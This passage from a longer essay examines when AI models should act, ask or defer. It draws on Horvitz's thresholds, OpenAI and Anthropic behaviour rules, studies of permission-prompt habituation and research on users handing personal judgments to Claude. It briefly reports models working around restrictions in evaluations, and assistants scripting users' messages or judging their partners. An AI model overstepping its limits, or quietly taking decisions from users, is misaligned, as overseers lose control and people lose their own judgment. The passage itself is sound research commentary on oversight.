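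### The thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for when an assistant should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook email. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The rule deals with uncertainty about what the user wants, whereas learning to defer compares how accurate the person and the system are.

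Suppose a publisher emails the head teacher to offer a demonstration on Thursday, and her assistant could accept for her. Let *p* be the probability that she wants the assistant to accept. Accepting is worth 10 if she wants that and −20 if she doesn't, because she would have to back out. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first subtracts 1 for the interruption, and the assistant then accepts only if she says yes.

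| Option | Expected value | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.50 | *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20 | −18.5 | −5 | 9.4 |
| Ask first | 10*p* − 1 | −0.5 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 1 is more than 0, which means *p* is above 0.10. Accepting is better than asking when 30*p* − 20 is more than 10*p* − 1, which means *p* is above 0.95. The assistant should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.10, ask when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.95, and accept when *p* is above 0.95. If it couldn't ask, it should accept when *p* is above two-thirds.

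If the head teacher is in the middle of a lesson, the loss from interrupting her might be 4. The same calculation then gives a narrower band, from 0.40 to 0.80. The assistant interrupts her less, but it also accepts some invitations it would otherwise have asked about. More generally, if a wanted action gains *g*, an unwanted one loses *l* and a question loses *c*, the assistant should ask when *p* is between *c*/*g* and 1 − *c*/*l*. With the gain and loss in this example, the band disappears once *c* reaches about 6.7.

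The formula also shows why making actions reversible helps. If the head teacher could cancel the demonstration with one click, the loss from a mistaken acceptance might be 2 instead of 20. If the loss from asking a question is 1, the assistant should then ask only when *p* is between 0.10 and 0.50, and can accept without asking when *p* is above 0.50.

These values change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A failure to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. He also found that the longer a message was, up to a point, the longer people spent on it before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user ignored a question, the program waited for a while, apologised and disappeared. It also did less when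 it had less information. For example, if it couldn't identify a day for a meeting, it showed the likely week instead of guessing.

### What the thresholds leave out

When the assistant asks about Thursday, the head teacher may realise that she hasn't decided what the scheme is for, and that a demonstration will be of little use until she has. The calculation leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that she already either wants the demonstration or doesn't, and that a question only reveals which.

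If *p* is 0.97, accepting is worth 9.1 and asking is worth 8.7, so the assistant should accept. But if the question also has a one in ten chance of prompting a thought worth 5, asking is worth 9.2 and is the better option. Such effects are plausible, since asking people to identify the assumptions in an AI's plan reduced their overreliance in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

A question helps only if the user pays attention to it. If the head teacher says yes to everything, asking leads to the same result as accepting and also interrupts her. Asking too often can create this habit. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train people to confirm everything automatically. A fixed figure for the burden of a question therefore misses its effect on how carefully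 the user reads the next one.

Some choices also belong to the user however confident the assistant is. An assistant that had read all of a couple's messages might be 99 per cent sure what they would name their baby, but it still shouldn't register the name without asking. Horvitz's model can represent this by assigning a lower value to an unrequested action, even when it is the right one. Suppose accepting the invitation unasked is worth only 5 when the head teacher wants it, while accepting with her agreement is still worth 10, minus the penalty for asking. Asking then beats accepting at every value of *p*, including 1. But the formula can't identify which choices to treat this way, so somebody has to decide beforehand that the purpose of a reading scheme belongs to the user and the delivery slot doesn't.

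Higher-level decisions raise a further problem, because the person may not yet have a preference for the assistant to estimate. The head teacher either wants to see the publisher on Thursday or doesn't, but she may not have decided whether test results matter more than a taste for reading. A confident estimate of her answer could then be little more than a guess about which suggestion she would accept.

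### The developers' rules

Companies that build assistants don't publish thresholds like these, but they write rules about when their models should ask. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which is close to Horvitz's comparison without the numbers. Before asking, they should look for the answer in the conversation, in files or on the web. If a question would be trivial, they should state an assumption that the user can correct, and they should usually attempt the task anyway.

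In OpenAI's examples, a person who asks about colleges in Rochester should get a list for Rochester, New York, with an invitation to say if they meant another Rochester. A person who wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband should get questions about the tone and any special memories, since a generic card wouldn't be much use. If a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, the agent should offer to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them.

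For longer tasks, the same rules required an agreed scope that set which goals the agent could pursue, what it could spend or change and when it had to pause. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant working under a contract. In one example, an agent planning a business trip to London confirms the dates, the area for the hotel and a budget of $4,000 before it books anything. Agents were not allowed to go beyond the scope, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's best interest. If an agent thought a wider scope would help, it had to ask for one.

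These rules work best when users already know what they want. The traveller can easily correct an assumption that he prefers non-stop flights. But if an assistant tells the head teacher that it has given test results and ease of teaching equal weight, she can correct that only if she has a view on how much each should matter. Stating the assumption is still better than hiding it, but she may well read it without questioning it.

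OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since then, most recently in October 2026, when it announced the revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company organised the new version around five values, including human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, although the new one has more on what to do when a request may not match what the user would want on reflection.

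The passages that Mowshowitz quotes describe two mistakes. A model can follow instructions only literally and fail people in situations they didn't foresee, or it can privately decide what someone really wants and so take the decision away from them. OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond if shown an overlooked consequence or given a chance to think, and to raise such points when appropriate. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that she may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

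In Horvitz's terms, a high *p* isn't always enough to justify acting. An assistant that is 97 per cent sure the user will regret the email has a good reason to mention it, but no authority to leave the email unsent. The principle is clear, but it may be hard to apply. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they offer little guidance in difficult cases. He also notes that users can now override the rule on limiting side effects.

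*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment. It asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to unstated standards and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic thinks pausing is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This fits the thresholds, since a larger possible loss widens the range in which asking is best.

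Anthropic also accepts that people will rely on Claude for some tasks, but holds that it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. One person who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while another may be trying to learn. The head teacher would probably be glad never to fill in another order form, but a trainee who wanted to learn how to judge a reading scheme might later regret having let the assistant judge one for them.

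This standard is good but hard for an assistant to apply, because the head teacher and the trainee could type the same request. A person can also endorse her reliance on an assistant without understanding how much she has delegated. The head teacher might say, after some thought, that she is happy for the assistant to do the comparison, without realising that this includes choosing the criteria. Her endorsement would mean more if the assistant had first told her which choices it was making.

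### What assistants do in practice

Written rules are not a reliable guide to behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how closely the models follow it.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), an early independent test by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, used language models to write requests and grade assistants' replies. It covered six kinds of behaviour, including asking for missing information and leaving important decisions to the user. Support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding manipulation of the user's values, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee good behaviour of every kind.

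The models in that study are now old, but testing newer ones wouldn't fix a limitation in how it tests whether assistants ask questions. The test uses requests that lack something important, so an assistant that asked about everything could do well on it. A better test would also include requests that an assistant can carry out without asking.

In *Ambig-SWE* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues gave coding agents descriptions of real software problems, some complete and some with details removed. When the agents could question a simulated user, they performed up to 74 per cent better on the incomplete descriptions than when they had to work without answers. But they struggled to tell the incomplete descriptions from the complete ones, so they didn't reliably know when they needed to ask. Horvitz's thresholds are of little help if the estimate of *p* is poor. Because the user was simulated,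 the experiment also doesn't measure how much the questions would burden a real person.

*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of longer tasks, also checks which gaps matter. It removes information about, for example, the goal or the constraints, then runs agents on the altered task to see whether the outcome changes. This helps separate useful questions from merely reasonable ones. If every plausible answer would lead the agent to do the same thing, asking gains nothing, however vague the request was.

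Anthropic's study of ordinary use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Across all its stops, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request and 11 per cent to get approval before acting. So the agent raises some higher-level decisions without the user prompting it.

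We can't tell from these figures how often the agent should have stopped, because choices it made silently aren't counted as stops. Stopping also doesn't necessarily return the decision to the user. In the coin-flip trial, participants discussed the analytical choices with the agent but still usually followed its preference. The same may happen when an agent offers two approaches and recommends one.

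Agents also have to stop when they reach a limit someone else has set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most of the incidents it examined, the company's models worked around a restriction when they could have stopped.

### Are questions paternalistic?

Many people would object that they use an assistant to avoid answering questions. If the head teacher asks which scheme to buy and gets five questions about her educational values, she may feel that the assistant is wasting her time or doubting that she has thought about it. Questions are also hardest to answer for the people who need the most help. A first-time house buyer who asks what to look for can't say how much she cares about the age of the wiring, because she doesn't yet know why it matters.

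Refusing to recommend anything can be worse than making a recommendation. If an assistant has good grounds for preferring one option but only lists the choices, it withholds the most useful thing it knows. The list isn't entirely neutral, since the assistant chooses what to include and what to put first.

One of OpenAI's examples from 2025 is open to this objection. A user fed up with her job says she is quitting tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. The model knows from earlier conversations that she is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI prefers that the model pause before drafting the letter and suggest other paths, and it counts simply writing the letter as a violation. It does tell the model to respect the user's decision once she understands the concern. But a draft does no harm until she sends it, so the model could write the letter and mention her savings in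 the same reply, which would give her the same warning without making her ask twice.

Asking users what they want is less open to the charge of paternalism. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a question leaves the choice with them. An assistant that silently decides that test results matter most takes more of the decision away from the head teacher than one that asks her. Questions are still tiresome, however, and developers have a reason to avoid them if users give higher ratings to assistants that just answer.

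Often the assistant can make a recommendation and still hand back the part of the decision that belongs to the user. For example, it could tell the head teacher that it recommends the reading scheme that is easier to teach, unless test results matter clearly more to her. She gets an immediate answer and the one consideration most likely to change it. If she has no view on that, she at least knows what to think about.

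She might still tell the assistant to just pick one. If she were buying a book for herself, respecting her autonomy would mean picking one, and asking more questions would be paternalistic. But she is choosing a reading scheme for children who haven't agreed to let an assistant set the school's priorities. The assistant can't make her think about those priorities, and refusing to help until she did would be odd. It can pick a scheme and state plainly which priority it assumed, so that she or the governors can object.

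A conditional recommendation works less well for the person who asks what to do about her job. She hasn't said what is wrong, so the assistant would have to give separate advice for each possible cause, most of it irrelevant. She could answer a question about what is wrong in a few seconds, and almost any answer would change the advice. She may also realize as she types that she hadn't put the problem into words before.

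## How product design and habit make people hand over earlier

People usually type their questions to an AI assistant into an empty box, so they can hand over a problem before they have worked out what it is. Someone wondering what to do about her job can ask straight away, whereas a careers adviser might first have her fill in a form about her pay, her manager and where she wants to live.

### From the empty box to the accept button

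This argument is based on what the box allows rather than on an experiment, and the related evidence is mixed. In the experiment that put a chatbot below the answer box, many people used it even for simple sums that hardly anyone said they would want help with, so having somewhere to ask seems to make people ask earlier. But people can also define a problem after a poor first request. Stanford's SALT Lab studied conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, and Anthropic published some early results that August. Over half of the conversations involved delegating something that affected other people or was hard to undo. When Claude misunderstood a request, the friction often led people to clarify what they wanted. They would have less reason to clarify if Claude gave a fluent reply based on a wrong guess.

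When an assistant gives a finished answer, the person has to decide whether to object to it. If the head teacher gets three reading schemes with their drawbacks instead of one recommendation, she still has to choose, although the assistant has picked the shortlist. In the study of forcing designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often if they had to answer, click or wait before seeing them, so the timing of a finished answer matters. The idea that options would leave more of the decision to the person is only an argument, because that study didn't compare a set of options with a single answer.

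When an assistant writes a complete message, the user only has to send it. If it instead advises the unhappy employee to complain to her manager, she still has to find the words, and while looking for them she may notice that she doesn't want to complain. A finished email removes that pause. This too has been partly tested. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions expressed in people's texts. That result doesn't show whether people send messages they would otherwise have held back.

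Many assistants also end a reply by offering a next step. After scoring four schemes, an assistant might ask the head teacher whether it should draft the order form for the top-scoring one. Saying yes is easy, and it assumes she has already chosen that scheme. This effect is plausible, but the case for it again rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. An offer can also help, such as a suggestion to ask the publisher for a trial set first.

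One-click acceptance makes saying yes easier than saying no, since a refusal usually requires an explanation or another instruction. In some products, one click can also settle later decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of users of its coding agent had ever turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Nearly half of those who run it from the command line had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. These figures don't measure what the same people would have done without these options.

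### How approval becomes routine

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Most requests are harmless, so reading one carefully usually doesn't change the answer, and clicking yes lets the work continue at once. Earlier research summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people pay less attention to warnings as they see more of them, and that showing people a request doesn't ensure they understand it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on review when they were tired, rushed or overloaded. So a long run of approvals is poor evidence that someone trusts the agent.

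Reading the prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports the researchers examined, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information to judge the request. Incident reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these numbers don't measure how much risk automatic approval adds.

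According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Such a high rate could also come from careful review, since if 98 requests in 100 are safe, someone who reads every one and never makes a mistake will approve 98 per cent. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

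The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual. But they were in a test environment with no work of their own to lose, which might have made them less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The drop is consistent with people forming a habit, but this comparison can't prove it.

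Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent that can now work for longer without stopping. It published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which it says blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. By default, most individual actions on the affected plans now go ahead without a click. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

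An independent study found a similar drift in code review, where people judge whole pieces of work instead of single steps. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths of people's reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

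The agents' code may have improved, since their developers updated them during the period and the researchers had no measure of its quality. Better code would attract fewer comments even if reviewers inspected it as closely, because they largely comment on things they want changed. The drop in comments therefore seems to be weaker evidence of habit than Yu and colleagues think. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as closely. Reviewers may also have commented less because they had more to get through, as the rise in the typical wait for a review from 3.9 to 13.5 hours suggests.

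### Commands and plans

Claude Code users who refuse only 3 per cent of permission prompts reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Plans are easier to judge because they describe an approach in ordinary language, come up much less often, and concern what users want, which users know better than the agent does. Commands concern how a computer should carry something out, which many users know less about than the agent does. The difference fits Anthropic's finding that users make most of the planning decisions in coding sessions and few of the execution decisions.

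Attention is probably only part of the explanation. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and plans may need changing more often than commands do. People who ask for a plan may also already be more careful. A high rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans people approve. Measuring that would take a test with planted bad plans, like the one with planted commands.

Even so, the gap is a good reason to ask people about goals and methods, and to rely on something other than their vigilance to stop dangerous commands. Suppose the head teacher's agent asks 60 times for permission to open a publisher's web page, and once to give test results and ease of teaching equal weight. If all 61 requests look alike, she may well approve the weighting without thinking about it, even though it determines which scheme wins. It would be better to ask her only about the weights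 and tell her what would change if she altered them.

An agent still needs limits on what it can do after the user approves its plan, since a command that deletes the wrong folder won't appear in any plan. But limits don't prevent every unwanted action. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they had asked without exceeding their permissions. For example, an agent with permission to send email could ask four publishers for quotes when the head teacher wanted one. The same paper suggests that prompts could make clear whether the user can recover from an action, which would help the head teacher decide which requests to check carefully.

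### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, using data from before the automated reviewer became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

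These figures could mean that people tire of approval prompts, see nothing terrible happen, and switch the prompts off without ever deciding how much they want to delegate. Anthropic favours a different reading, in which experienced users shift to a more effective kind of oversight. They stop approving each step, watch the work as a whole, and step in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting give Anthropic's reading some support. About 32 per cent of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply technical context, and another 17 per cent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. But automatic approval would produce some of the rise in interruptions anyway, because users who have turned prompts off can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that new users started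 with manual approval because it was the default. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the rise, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91 turns in 100 run without interrupting.

The comparison may also reflect who becomes an experienced user more than how people change with experience. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the results in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

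Drift and better-placed oversight can both occur, even in the same person. If most people catch between 5 and 17 per cent of dangerous commands by reading prompts, someone who turns the prompts off out of boredom gives up only a little protection and may have more attention left for the work as a whole. She still has to notice trouble while the agent is running, and a count of interruptions can't show whether she does, because it leaves out the times when she should have interrupted and didn't.

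Watching the agent also works better for some tasks than for others. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the code before they release it. The head teacher can't test a reading scheme in an afternoon, so if her agent compared the wrong things, she might see no reason to interrupt. Complexity makes supervision harder too. When other companies built agents on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex tasks. This may be because complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve one by one.

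### Handing over personal decisions

An ordinary conversation usually has no approval prompt. The assistant gives a verdict or drafts a message, and the user decides whether to act on it. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom were at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often such exchanges could undermine people's own judgment.

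The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so they mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. Two of their three scales concern delegation. The rates in the table are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

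| Rating | Value judgments | Conversations | Actions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps the user clarify her own values | Nearly all | It helps clarify her goals, or does only low-stakes or technical tasks | Nearly all |
| Mild | She sometimes asks its opinion on values but keeps authority | About 1 in 70 | She asks for direction on minor decisions, such as whether to send a message now | About 1 in 47 |
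| Moderate | She regularly treats it as the judge of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 | She hands over some significant decisions or actions | About 1 in 113 |
| Severe | She systematically hands over moral judgment | About 1 in 2,100 | She hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

The third scale covers distorted beliefs, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion. On this scale, 1 in 1,300 conversations was rated severe. All these rates are low, but assistants have many users. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean almost 17,000 conversations a day.

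The figures are rough because a model rated the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On 50 conversations that a person also rated, Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. One level separates moderate from severe, so a few wrong ratings could substantially change the figures for the rarest cases.

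The problem is most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment. The rate was about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use. Rates were also higher among people who were in distress, emotionally attached to the assistant or inclined to treat it as an authority.

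When people delegated value judgments, Claude often judged someone's character, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. When people delegated actions, the most common pattern was a complete script. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages, chose the emojis and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back to ask what to say next.

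Some later regretted it. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some had sent Claude's messages to a partner, a former partner or a relative, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true number is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the assistant. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and without a comparison group the study can't show how many of these users would have sent something just as bad on their own, or how many others sent something better because they had help.

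Users nearly always asked for the scripts and verdicts. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment, with Claude obliging instead of redirecting them. This description matches the transcripts, but it is also convenient for the company that designed the assistant. When a user asked "what should I say?", Claude could have asked what she wanted the other person to understand.

A high rating also doesn't mean that the delegation was premature. Someone might ask an assistant to write a whole letter to her landlord because she knows exactly what she wants to say and hates writing letters. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't a problem in itself. They are concerned with whether it leads a person to false beliefs or away from her own values, which is often impossible to tell from a single conversation.

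### A rise without a known cause

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues used a different sample to look for changes over time. They rated over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

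People talked about personal subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so a change of topic can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase. If the new models were the only cause, the rate would probably have jumped suddenly, but it rose over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in an assistant as they got used to it.

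The mix of rated conversations may also have changed while people's behaviour hardly did. Suppose 10 of every 100 rated conversations involve handing over a personal decision, and 50 are complaints about basic mistakes. If better models eliminate 30 of those complaints, the personal conversations rise from 10 to 14 per cent of the sample, even though their number hasn't changed. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, so the rise is a reason to keep measuring but not good evidence that people in general are handing over more.

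### What user ratings reward

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds and was similar across subjects, so people rating more generously when they talk about their relationships can't fully explain it.

If people tend to prefer replies that make a decision for them, training could lead later assistants to produce more such replies, even if no developer intends it. Developers commonly collect judgments of which replies people like better, then train a preference model to predict those judgments. The preference model can learn from them to give higher scores to replies that make the decision, and the assistant's training then rewards the replies that score highly.

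Selection can turn a fairly rare kind of reply into the usual one. Suppose one reply in five makes the decision for the user, and the developer generates ten replies to each request and keeps the one that a preference model scores highest. If the model always gave higher scores to replies that decide, the chosen reply would decide for the user 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If its scores didn't depend on whether a reply decides, the figure would stay at 20 per cent.

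In a test of this kind, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and chose among them using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly for replies the preference model favoured did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore didn't fully reproduce the danger from raw user ratings, but it didn't protect against it either. The result is only approximate, because the model that graded the replies sometimes gave near-identical ones different grades.

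The ratings are also hard to interpret. Each one applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that handed the decision back. Some people may have given a thumbs up because the advice was good. But the tendency fits the earlier experiment on forcing designs, in which the people who liked a system most tended to do worst when its advice was wrong. Developers also train assistants on written principles about respecting users' choices, which can have the opposite effect.

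Part of the trouble is that people usually rate a reply before they know how things turned out. Ratings were well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values, often including regret. Sharma and colleagues suggest investigating training on people's longer-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. A rating given in the week after a message was sent would probably be more informative than one given when it was drafted, although many users would never supply it. Later ratings also wouldn't catch every mistake. People who had adopted false beliefs in a conversation, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings, and most of them apparently kept those beliefs.

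## Whether people catch the assistant's errors

People who give a wrong answer a high rating have usually not noticed that it is wrong. They would have had to check it to notice, and if the assistant is nearly always right, most of their checks would find no errors.

### When a check is worth making

A check pays for itself when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*,

where *e* is the share of the assistant's answers that are wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss if an error gets through and *k* is the cost of the check.

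Suppose an office manager has an AI assistant process invoices. An error that gets through costs £200. Checking an invoice costs £5 of her time and catches half the errors. If 10 per cent of the invoices are wrong, each check saves 0.10 × 0.5 × £200 = £10 on average, which is more than it costs, so she should check. If 1 per cent are wrong, each check saves £1 on average, so she should stop. She breaks even when 5 per cent are wrong.

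| Per 100 invoices | 10% wrong, all checked | 1% wrong, none checked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that get through | 5 | 1 |
| Loss from those errors | £1,000 | £200 |
| Cost of checking | £500 | £0 |
| Total | £1,500 | £200 |

A person who stops checking when she switches to a better assistant can still let fewer errors through. Evidence that people check less as assistants improve therefore does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

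### When less checking does harm

A few errors can cost far more than the rest, and an average error rate does not show this. If a payment to the wrong bank account loses £2,000, a check on new account details saves £10 on average, even when only 1 per cent are wrong. The manager should keep checking new account details after she stops checking everything else, but a long run of correct invoices may lead her to stop checking those details too.

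Errors can also occur together. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the assistant has misread a tax rule and got all 100 invoices wrong. The average is still one error per 100 invoices, so a manager who considers each invoice separately will check none. But finding one error would lead her to the rest. If each check has an even chance of catching the mistake, checking five invoices before she sends any would catch it 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The five checks cost £25 and save about £194 on average.

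The most awkward case is an assistant whose remaining errors are hard to see. Suppose a new version lowers the error rate from 10 to 8 per cent, but a check now catches only a tenth of the errors. Each check saves £1.60 on average, which is less than it costs, so she should stop checking. Eight errors per 100 then get through instead of five, and the total cost rises from £1,500 to £1,600. Checking harder in the same way wouldn't help her, so she needs a better check or a different way of dividing the work.

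All this assumes she knows the error rate. She has to estimate it from the errors she notices, and once she stops checking she may notice none, even if an update has made the assistant worse. A few random checks can be worthwhile for that reason alone.

### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied missed errors in cockpits and control rooms long before people had AI assistants. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid monitored the instruments better. People with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not flag, and errors of commission, following its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

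A related problem is "complacency", in which people monitor a system too little because they expect it to work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both problems and explained them in terms of attention. Complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training doesn't eliminate them.

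A missed error doesn't prove complacency, however. Someone with three other tasks loses more by stopping to check, so she may be right to check less. To show that she checked too little, one would need to know how valuable her attention was to those other tasks.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asks whether a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. In his model, a recruiter can either rely on the AI or examine a candidate thoroughly, which takes effort but always gives the right answer. If a right decision is worth ten times that effort, the recruiter examines a candidate only when, given the AI's assessment, the chance that the candidate is good enough is between 10 and 90 per cent.

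The recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because he examines everyone, or with a perfect AI, even though he examines nobody. With an AI in between, he doesn't examine candidates whom it rates as 95 per cent likely to be good. He accepts them all, and one in 20 isn't good. Accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves. The recruiter is never worse off, because he skips the effort only when avoiding it matters more to him than the mistakes. But the lost accuracy hurts an employer who cares more about it than he does.

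Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew the candidates' actual scores. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI systems, and he told those with AI how accurate their system was. Twelve of the applications were for practice, with feedback, and the results cover the other 32.

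| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent system, but the two groups' rates of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 75 per cent group did better on a score that also took their confidence into account, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the time people spent but too strong for the quality of their decisions.

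Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85 per cent system would have done much better alone. To score 74 per cent with it, recruiters must have overruled about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones per 100 applications. On these figures, an employer would do better to let the system decide than to give recruiters a less accurate one to keep them alert. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the percentage. For example, one system was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well", which may have affected how closely people looked.

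### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

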